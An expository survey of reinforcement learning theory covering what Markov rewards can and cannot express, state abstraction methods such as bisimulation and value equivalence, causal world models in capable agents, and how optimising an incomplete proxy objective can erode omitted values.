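| Direct route, unless cancelled | −2 | 10% | yes |
| Detour, unless cancelled | −3 | 0% | yes |

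The owner prefers the detour when the delivery is certain, and the direct route when it may be cancelled. This violates independence, because the only change is to mix the same chance of cancellation into both plans. The goal can also violate continuity. Choosing between the routes by coin toss scores −5 with a 10% chance of breakage, which is better than the detour. But any higher chance of taking the direct route exceeds the breakage limit, so the plan goes from better than the detour to worse without ever being equally good.

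Every expected sum of rewards is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence. This means no reward function can express the owner's goal, however much the robot remembers. For example, if we replace the limit with a penalty of $c$ for a broken vase, the direct route scores $-4 - 0.2c$. The robot then always takes the direct route if $c$ is below 10 and always takes the detour if $c$ is above 10. At exactly 10, the routes are equally good. No penalty makes the coin toss better than both routes, although it is the best plan within the limit. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with the general point that a single reward usually can't replace constraints.

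A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the owner's goal is irrational. Before learning whether the delivery will go ahead, the owner would pay to have the robot use the direct route. Once the delivery is certain, the owner would pay again to switch to the detour. Money pumps exploit this kind of reversal. But limits on averages are common in practice. A firm with a thousand robots may have insurance that covers a hundred broken vases, and may reasonably tell each robot to keep its chance of breakage below 10%. The firm's goal concerns the total number of broken vases and could satisfy independence, even though the instruction it gives each robot violates it.

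### Risk and memory

Goals that penalise variance cause a related problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 that it can't control, then chooses between actions worth 0 and 1. Suppose the two initial rewards are equally likely and the agent's score is its mean total reward minus four times the variance.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
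|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, but the agent can't follow it if its state doesn't record that reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. With no discounting, the axiom would require the agent to be indifferent between a certain total of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, because both options add an extra reward of 1 with probability ½ and differ only in which future it is added to. But an agent that dislikes variance prefers the certain total.

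The standard reply to such examples is that the state was too small. If we add the first reward to the state, a Markov reward of 1 for choosing the opposite makes the right policy optimal. We can repair the painting robot example in the same way by recording the robot's last colour in the state. The state then consists of a door and one of three records (red, blue or nothing yet), and the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the new colour differs from the recorded one. A *reward machine* organises such memory into a finite set of internal states, which change as the agent acts and determine which reward function applies at each moment.

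Memory increases the number of states. The painting robot now has six instead of two, and in general a machine with $m$ internal states can multiply the number of states by $m$. A state that records the whole history allows any utility function over histories, but then no state ever recurs.

Often an agent only needs to remember a summary of its past. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues on *stock-augmented* decisions, which supports goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. The "stock" is a running total of rewards, and the agent doesn't need to know how it reached its present level. If the goal is a total between 5 and 7 and the stock is already 6, the agent should avoid any further reward above 1, but if the stock is 2, it should look for more.

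But adding memory can't fix a violation of the independence axiom, and the variance penalty violates that axiom too. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. The order reverses if we mix each with an even chance of 0, because the first then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of −3, while the second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.5. So although a larger state lets us make the best policy optimal in the example above, no reward function, with or without memory, ranks all lotteries over totals as the variance penalty does.

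### Other languages for goals

If rewards can't express a goal, a designer can describe it in some other way. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, called formalisms, and settles for all 289 ordered pairs whether one can express everything the other can. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies considered may choose actions at random but depend only on the current state, and the discount factor is fixed.

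*Linear temporal logic*, one of the alternatives, builds statements about a whole run from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example "always avoid the vase until the parcel is delivered". Each statement is true or false of a run, and a policy's score is the probability that the statement is true of its run. The table lists this and four other formalisms, along with something each one can't express.

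| Formalism | Score of a policy | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum of rewards | doors of different colours, either way round |
| Reward machine | the same, but rewards also depend on a finite memory | arriving eventually, however late |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that a statement is true | a strict ranking of three certain runs |
| Limit average reward | average reward per step in the long run | avoiding damage that affects only the start |
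| Utility over whole runs | expected utility | a chance of at least 50%, with no preference for more |

When there is no randomness, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of each policy's run, so it can give three policies at most two different scores.

Suppose a robot goes through a door with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise waits. It is certain to go through eventually if $\varepsilon$ is above zero, but never will if $\varepsilon$ is zero. A temporal-logic score for eventually going through therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $\varepsilon$ is positive. A reward machine with discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly. With a reward of 1 for going through and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ has an expected return of only about 0.01.

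Subramani and colleagues found that reward machines, temporal logic, limit average rewards and two other formalisms can each express a task that the other four can't. Some formalisms can express every task that those below them in the comparison can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. This limits what a designer gains from a more expressive formalism, since an agent also has to be able to learn from the objective.

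Skalse and Abate also showed in 2023 that Markov rewards cannot express some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and *modal* tasks. A modal task concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is always keeping open a way back to the start. A designer who knows a building's layout could list the rooms with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But the list would be wrong in a building with different doors, even though the instruction is the same.

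*Lexicographic* objectives give one goal absolute priority over another, for example by using delivery time only to break ties between equally safe policies. Subramani and colleagues prove that some of these rankings cannot be represented by any numerical score, for the same reason that absolute priorities between goods may have no utility function. Shakerinava and colleagues studied lexicographic objectives in 2025, and Abel and Ho list them among the goal languages more expressive than Markov reward.

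A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty can still make a policy with the right priorities optimal. But how large it must be depends on the environment. If the direct route breaks the vase on 20% of trips, any penalty above 10 makes the robot take the detour. If it breaks the vase once in a thousand trips, the penalty must be above 2,000. A designer who wants safety to come first in every environment therefore can't choose the penalty in advance.

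### Drives

Animals' needs may not fit the axioms, although animals are often given as examples of reward maximisers. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that biological agents violate both completeness and independence.

Their argument against completeness is about survival and reproduction. Evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, since each only has to be viable in its own niche. They conclude that survival is a condition to satisfy and doesn't depend on a complete ordering. This is a weak objection to the reward hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns the goals of one agent, and a grasshopper's own preferences could be complete even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass.

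The argument against independence concerns drives such as hunger and temperature regulation. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives does not defeat the hypothesis, because a formula can combine them into one number and the state can record how their importance changes. But they argue that drives have lethal limits, and so work more like constraints than like quantities to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" has a constrained goal, and its best policy may be to forage only half the time, at random. This goal violates independence in the same way as the parcel robot's.

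A lethal limit probably does not have to work this way. Suppose a bird needs ten seeds to survive the night. It should prefer an even chance of twelve seeds or none to a guaranteed eight, because eight are not enough. Its behaviour has a sharp threshold, but a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying explains it and satisfies every classical axiom. Independence fails only if the limit applies to an average over possible outcomes, such as the probability of death. Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals have limits of that kind.

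Studies have also found that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" do better in changing environments than agents with a single reward. These findings may show that keeping objectives separate helps an agent to learn, but a single reward function might still be able to describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

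### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho separate these questions by treating rewards as the form of a goal, or its syntax, and the preferences over policies that the rewards represent as its meaning, or semantics. The theorems about the doors and temporal γ-indifference concern which meanings a given form can express. How easily an agent can learn, plan or generalise with a goal depends on the goal's form, so it may differ between two goals with the same meaning. For example, someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two aims call for roughly the same behaviour, but planning a meal is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

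Their distinction also explains why Markov rewards remain standard despite their limits. An algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, without considering how the agent got there. This method, called *dynamic programming*, works because a Markov reward ignores the past. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't express the painting robot's goal of making the doors different.

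Combining goals raises a similar issue. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows two good routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. If the rat wants all three, averaging the routes may take it straight to the large cheese, so that it misses both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. A designer can do this by adding two rewards together and letting the agent plan again. Blending two trained policies instead may produce behaviour that serves neither goal.

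## When can states of the environment be merged without changing what the agent does?

The painting robot needed extra states because its goal depended on the past. More often, designers want fewer states, because a model that lists every detail of a house is too large to solve or to learn. They can safely merge two states if the difference between them never changes which action is best, and theorists have found several conditions that guarantee this.

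### Bisimulation

The strictest condition in common use is *bisimulation*. It sorts states into groups such that, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group and every action $a$:

- **Rewards match:** $R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a)$.
- **Transitions match:** for every group $C$, $\sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s_2, a)$.

Two states in the same group may lead to different individual states, as long as they have the same chance of reaching each group. The groups then form an MDP of their own, and someone who knows only the current group can predict future rewards as well as someone who knows the exact state. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) traces the idea to the study of concurrent computer systems and describes this kind of abstraction as "deliberately strong".

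An algorithm can find the coarsest grouping of this kind by starting with all the states in one group and splitting it wherever rewards differ. It then keeps splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, until no such group remains.

Suppose the parcel robot's state includes the vase bit, but the reward is −1 per step whatever happens to the vase. Two states that differ only in the vase bit then give the same reward for every action and lead to the same positions with the same probabilities. They are bisimilar, so the designer can drop the bit. This halves the number of states, and the robot chooses exactly as it did before.

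If the reward function also subtracts 5 for breaking the vase, entering the vase's spot earns −6 if the vase is intact and −1 if it is already broken, so the merged states next to that spot must split in two. States one step further back still have matching immediate rewards, but they now lead to states in different groups, so they must split as well. The splitting spreads back to every position from which the robot can still reach the vase. The model must therefore record whether the vase is broken for most positions in the house, even though the penalty applies to one event in one place.

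### From the whole model to the best action

Bisimulation preserves more than an agent needs to choose well. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged it and four weaker conditions into a hierarchy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises what two standard kinds of algorithm can do at each level. Planning algorithms compute a policy from the merged model. *Q-learning* uses experience to estimate the value of each action, which is the expected return from taking it now and following some policy afterwards.

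| Merged states must agree on | What the model can discard | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions between groups | details that affect neither | optimal | optimal |
| every action's value under every policy | how the value comes about | optimal | optimal |
| every action's value under the best policy | values under worse policies | optimal | optimal |
| the best action and its value | how bad the other actions are | optimal | estimates may never settle, but the actions they favour are optimal |
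| the best action | how good the situation is | can fail | can fail |

The grouping in the second row can discard differences in risk. Suppose the only door in one hallway leads to a room worth 5, and the only door in another leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0. The hallways have the same value under every policy, but they are not bisimilar, because their doors lead to different groups. An owner who dislikes risk would want to tell them apart. Grouping states only by their value under the best policy discards even more information, and Mahadevan (2026), in *Universal Decision Learners*, warns against treating such a grouping as a bisimulation.

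Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with a grid world where the agent can also advance a colour or a counter, neither of which helps it reach the goal. Advancing the counter always carries the same penalty, but the penalty for advancing the colour depends on the current colour. A model that preserves every action's value under the best policy must therefore record the colour to represent the exact penalty for an action the agent has no reason to take. A model that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both the colour and the counter. With ten colours and ten counter settings, the original has 100 states for each position, the first model has 10 and the second has 1.

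Preserving only the best action is not enough, because states with the same best action can differ greatly in value. Suppose rooms A and B each contain a box, and opening it gives a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B. Each room's door locks behind the robot, and every other action gives −1, so opening the box is best in both rooms. From the hall, A is two steps away and B is one, and each step gives −1. The robot should go to A and score 10 − 2 = 8. But if the model merges A and B, both routes seem to lead to the same place, so the robot takes the shorter one to B and scores −1. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search over policies directly may still work on such a model. In this example, the policy "go to A, then open the box" is still available.

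The size of the vase penalty determines which levels allow a starting state with the vase intact to be merged with one where it is already broken. With no penalty, every level merges them. With a penalty of 1, the direct route is best in both states, but it is worth −5 if the vase is intact and −4 if it is already broken, so only the last level merges them. With a penalty of 5, the best routes differ, so merging the states at any level would be a mistake.

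More states can be merged if actions can also be renamed. A robot should turn opposite ways in a house and its mirror image, but the two are the same problem if "left" in one is treated as "right" in the other. An *MDP homomorphism* merges states and actions in this way, subject to the same two conditions as bisimulation. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider exact matches of rewards and transitions too restrictive for many applications. They prove that the optimal policy is still preserved under a strictly weaker condition, that each merged state's value is a weighted average of the original values.

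### Merging states that are only similar

No two states of a real house are exactly alike, so exact conditions may merge nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a revised version of a 2016 conference paper, calculate how much an agent can lose by merging states that are merely similar. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for every action, the optimal values in any two merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$. An agent that follows the merged model's optimal policy $\pi$ in the original environment then satisfies, from every state $s$,

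$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable expected return. The proof has three steps:

1. The action values in the merged model differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The model may overrate the action it favours and underrate the best one, each by this amount. One choice therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
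3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$ again.

The bound is useful only if it is below the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Loss bound for ε = 0.001 | Bound is useless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.8 | ε = 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | ε = 0.005 |

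A designer usually doesn't know the optimal values in advance, and may compare rewards and transition probabilities instead. If the merged states' rewards, and their chances of reaching each group, differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(|S| - 1)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of original states. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $180{,}200\,\varepsilon$. It guarantees something only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000055, which is hardly different from an exact match.

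These are worst cases, and Abel and colleagues also tested merging by optimal value in small simulated tasks with $\gamma = 0.95$. In a ten-state chain, merging removed states without any loss, and in a grid with hidden mines the loss was very small. In a random MDP with 100 states, no two states matched exactly, and performance declined smoothly as merging increased. In a taxi task, the merged model was as good as the original up to $\varepsilon = 0.025$, but performance then dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that when merging removes a crucial fact, the taxi can't deliver its passenger and earns no reward, while the random MDP has many policies that are nearly as good as the best. They solved each task completely before merging its states, so the experiments show how far a task can shrink but not how to avoid solving it.

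Bisimulation itself can become a matter of degree if we define a distance between states. When there is only one action and each state has a definite successor, the distance is

$$d(s, t) = |R(s) - R(t)| + \gamma\, d(s', t'),$$

where $s'$ and $t'$ are the next states. If the next states are random, the last term instead measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Bisimilar states have a distance of 0.

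Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction*, illustrate such distances with a chain of three states. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to state 3, which leads to itself. Only state 2 gives a reward, which is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, states 2 and 3 are 1 apart, states 1 and 3 are 0.9 apart, and states 1 and 2 are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 apart. States 1 and 2 are the furthest apart even though their values, 0.9 and 1, are the closest, because the reward comes one step later from state 1 than from state 2.

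Anwer and colleagues merge two states if they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, or if a chain of states connects them with each state within $\varepsilon$ of the next. They claim that a policy from the merged model loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and report that experiments on small models agreed with this. But the bound can't hold for every chain, because small differences add up. Suppose a robot sorts 101 pots of grey paint, numbered from 0 (white) to 100 (black). Putting pot $i$ in the dark bin earns $i/100$, putting it in the light bin earns $1 - i/100$, and the task then ends. Neighbouring pots are 0.01 apart, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the rule merges them all, and the robot must treat white and black alike. Whatever it does, its expected loss on one of them is at least 0.5, although with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is only 0.2. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by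 requiring every pair of merged states to be similar.

A learning agent can also change how much it merges as it gains experience. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compares this to infants who first learn to stay upright and reach a parent, and refine their walking later. He proves that the error in an agent's estimates of the optimal values is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

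The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the original. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.05. The bound is then 5.5, and practice could lower it to 0.5. Once the learning error has also fallen to 0.05, the bound is 1, and more practice could at most halve it. Rosas's rule is to switch to a finer abstraction at about this point.

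Rosas varies the fineness of the grouping smoothly using *rate–distortion theory*, the part of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. For example, sorting eight equally likely states into two equal groups keeps one of the three bits of information. His method balances the number of bits against the distortion, measured by a behavioural distance, so it keeps the details that matter most for reward. It came close to optimal performance with heavily compressed states and actions, but the tasks were small enough to list every state.

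### Wrong models that rank policies correctly

The methods above start from an accurate description of the environment and simplify it. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a model does not have to be accurate at all. Take a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a value. A model's *Bellman update* is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of where that step leads:

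$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s').$$

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in the sets.

Suppose a lift stops at floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability, and the robot needs 2 more steps from floor 1 or 6 from floor 3. A model in which the lift always stops at floor 2, with 4 steps left, is wrong about every ride, but it gives the same expected number of steps, so it correctly ranks the lift against the stairs.

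This works in general because a policy's true value function is the only one that its own Bellman update leaves unchanged. A model that reproduces that update therefore gives the policy its true value, and a model that does so for every policy under consideration ranks them all correctly. Grimm and his co-authors show that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true environment remains. In their experiments, when models were too simple to capture everything, training them for value equivalence led to better behaviour than training them for accurate prediction. They suggest this helps explain the success of MuZero, which mastered Go and chess with a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves instead of board positions.

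### What another objective or an overseer needs

The lift model gives the correct cost of a delivery but the wrong floor for where the lift stops. If the robot's next parcel is on floor 2, the model is useless for planning how to fetch it. It also gives a wrong answer to anyone who wants to know where the robot will be after the ride, perhaps to keep a child out of its way.

Merged models have the same limitation, because the guarantees hold only for a given reward. If the robot's reward penalises only steps, it loses nothing when states that differ only in the vase are merged. But if the owner later adds a penalty of 5, nobody can work out the new best route from the merged model, and records of earlier trips don't help if they contain only merged states. An overseer who inspects the model for things the robot might damage won't find the vase either. The robot isn't concealing anything and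 acts optimally for its reward, but this doesn't make it safe if the reward omits something people care about.

A designer who foresees such questions can protect the relevant details by including them in each state's output. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, merged states must have the same output and matching transitions. The output may be the reward, but it can include any other observation. If it includes whether the vase is intact, states with an intact vase stay separate from states with a broken one, even when the reward ignores the vase. Zhang and colleagues also prove that many properties defined step by step, including safety conditions, carry over between the original system and the merged one, but details the designer didn't think to include can still be lost.

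### States that look alike

Sensors also merge states, but by how the states look rather than which action they require. When states that need different actions produce the same observation, researchers call this *state aliasing*.

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, and the robot must deliver its parcel to the middle one. It starts with equal probability at the left end, where there is a window, or at the right end, where there is a plant. The two cells next to the middle look the same, but the robot should move right from one and left from the other.

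A robot that remembers where it started arrives in 2 steps. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current view, so it must treat the two lookalike cells the same. If it always moves right in those cells, the robot arrives in 2 steps from the window end, but from the plant end it moves back and forth between the plant and the next cell forever. The best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin in the lookalike cells. The robot then goes the wrong way once on average, which adds 2 steps, for an average of 4. So no memoryless policy is optimal, though a single bit of memory would be enough. The need for a coin is also a sign that the observation is not a Markov state, because an MDP with a true Markov state always has an optimal policy without randomness.

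Designers can cause the same problem when they choose the groups themselves. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, give the example of a grid divided into three regions, each of which becomes one abstract state. The robot's chance of getting from the first region to the third in a few steps depends on where it entered the first, which the abstract state doesn't record. They therefore let each abstract transition depend on the previous region as well as the current one, since the previous region limits where the robot can have come in. They prove that when such a model meets their conditions, the agent can turn the model's policies into near-optimal ones for the full grid.

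An agent can also merge histories instead of observations. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves around an infinite grid and learns only whether each move has brought it closer to the goal or farther away. It can reach the goal in nearly the shortest time without seeing its position, just by sorting its histories into eight directions of movement.

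The agent practises from starting points within three steps of the goal and is then tested from starting points farther away. An agent that memorised the best move for each position or history would have no memorised move to use there, but the eight directions still work. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a bound on the loss in such tests, with one part for inaccuracy in the abstraction and another for limited experience. Using fewer abstract states reduces the loss from limited experience. The result does not explain how an agent could discover the eight directions for itself.

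### What a capable agent cannot discard

The hot-and-cold player can ignore its position because the same rule works everywhere. An agent that must cope with many changes to its environment can ignore less about that environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). A *causal model* describes which variables influence which, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened to change one.

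Suppose an agent reads a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. A falling reading goes with rain only because low air pressure causes both. If someone moves the needle by hand, the reading no longer predicts rain, and an agent that relies on the correlation will choose badly. To adapt correctly to such changes, an agent must respond differently depending on what caused the reading.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally under each of a large set of changes to its environment. These include interventions on single variables and random mixtures of such interventions, and the agent may use a different policy for each change. They prove that, in almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent is only close to optimal, its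 policies determine an approximate model.

The proof relies on the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 30%. With probability $q$, someone makes it rain artificially, and otherwise the weather takes its course, with an unknown chance of rain $p$. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when $q$ passes 0.125, then

$$0.125 + 0.875\,p = 0.3,$$

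so $p$ is 0.2. Anyone who can watch the agent respond to enough changes can therefore work out the probabilities behind its choices.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, apart from the decision itself. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most of what a robot does changes its surroundings. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in every case. It covers only variables that influence utility, so a robot rewarded for speed alone can satisfy it without representing the vase.

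Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt removed the restriction on what the agent can affect in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent pursues many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each transition probability $p$ in the environment, with

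$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, to estimate the chance that pushing a certain door opens it, we could offer a robot two ways to succeed. At the start, it must commit either to the door opening at most $k$ times in $n$ pushes or to it opening more than $k$ times. If the true probability is 0.7 and $n$ is 100, a perfect robot switches between the two when $k$ is about 70. An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. The error is limited because one of the options always has at least an even chance, so the robot never picks one with a chance below $(1-\delta)/2$. For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 when $n = 101$ and 0.02 when $n = 1{,}001$.

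The paper tests the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The paper also proves that, by contrast, an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals can have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

This fits value equivalence, where a model has to be closer to the truth if it must serve more policies and functions. It also suggests that an agent able to pursue many long goals will have to represent details that a specialist could drop by merging states, including the vase if some of its goals concern the vase. But the theorem doesn't cover details that the environment's states leave out. It shows that someone could reconstruct the agent's model by giving the agent enough goals and watching what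 it does, but not that the agent stores the model in a form that people can read.

The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the full state and get from any state to any other. If a house contains a breakable vase that no one can replace with a perfect copy, the second assumption fails, because the agent can't get from the broken vase back to the intact one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent represents irreversible damage, which is often what an overseer most wants to know about.

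## What happens when the objective omits something people care about?

The parcel robot breaks the vase if its reward counts only steps, however detailed its model of the house. This reward is a *proxy objective*, meaning one that an agent optimises in place of the objective its designers care about. Omitting something from the objective does more harm if the agent uses it up than if the agent leaves it alone.

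### Shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's utility $U(s)$ in state $s$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$. The robot gradually raises a proxy utility that depends only on the $J$ attributes, until the proxy can go no higher.

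Suppose a town has 10 hectares to divide between housing ($x$) and parkland ($y$). The residents value the result at $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the planning program counts only housing.

| Housing (the proxy) | Parkland | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The program helps at first because housing is scarce, so an extra hectare of housing is worth more than a hectare of park. After the halfway point, each conversion does more harm than good, and after 9 hectares the residents are worse off than when they started. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

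The parkland disappears completely because converting any that remains raises the proxy. In general, if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

In the town the damage is limited, because parkland can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It applies to any utility level $u$, however low, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts, and any omitted attribute. If the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to $u$ or below, whatever algorithm the robot uses. This holds for all such choices exactly when, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that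 is either impossible or worse than $u$.

For example, let the value be $-2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$, with $x + y = 10$ as before, but let $y$ go negative, as a bank balance can. The value is about −0.06 at (5, 5), −32 at (15, −5) and −1,024 at (20, −10).

A sufficient condition for compactness uses what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is how much utility a little more of it adds, relative to the resources this takes:

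$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Suppose that $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resource cost of each attribute stays above some positive minimum. Compactness then follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, which means that people get less and less from having more of the same thing.

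Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so utility is 16. If the proxy counts only the first two and the system raises both equally while the other two fall, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then drops to 14.1, when the first two are at 7.07 and the others at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that whichever two attributes the proxy counted, optimizing it eventually led to a loss of utility.

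Any of three changes to the model would prevent the loss. If the residents valued the town at $x + y$, with no diminishing returns, it would be worth 10 however they divided the land. If a law protected 2 hectares of park, the program would stop at (8, 2), which is worth 4.24, still more than the start. If the town could add housing without using land, it would lose no park.

The robot could also hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is suitable, any increase in it then also increases the person's utility. But all the land in the town is in use, so a program that had to preserve all 9 hectares of park could not build anything.

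The last possibility is to keep changing the proxy. At the start, the sensitivity of housing is $1/(2\sqrt{1}) = 0.5$ and that of parkland is $1/(2\sqrt{9}) \approx 0.17$, so housing is the right thing to count. The sensitivities are equal at 5 hectares each, and the residents should stop the program there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy like this guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, it might destroy a large amount of something omitted for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The method also requires the person to notice which omitted attribute has become scarce, and the robot to leave them free to change its objective.

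The theorem covers the eventual outcome but not how long the good phase lasts. The town remains better off than it was at the start until the program has converted eight of the nine hectares of park.

### Contracts that don't cover everything

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem between people. A *complete contingent contract* specifies what a worker or supplier gets for every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

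Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People can't think of every contingency, and writing down the rest takes effort. Some facts can't go into a contract because no court could verify them, just as some can't go into a reward because no known technique could learn them. The parties to a contract may also leave gaps on purpose and renegotiate when they know more, as designers plan to revise a reward after seeing what a system does. They conclude that designers should routinely expect misspecified rewards and plan for them.

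Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need weaker rewards for speed than its designers could give it, because cooperation with other drivers is harder to reward. The lesson only partly applies to programs, though. A fixed salary works because teachers have their own reasons to teach well, but a constant reward gives a program no basis for choosing one action over another.

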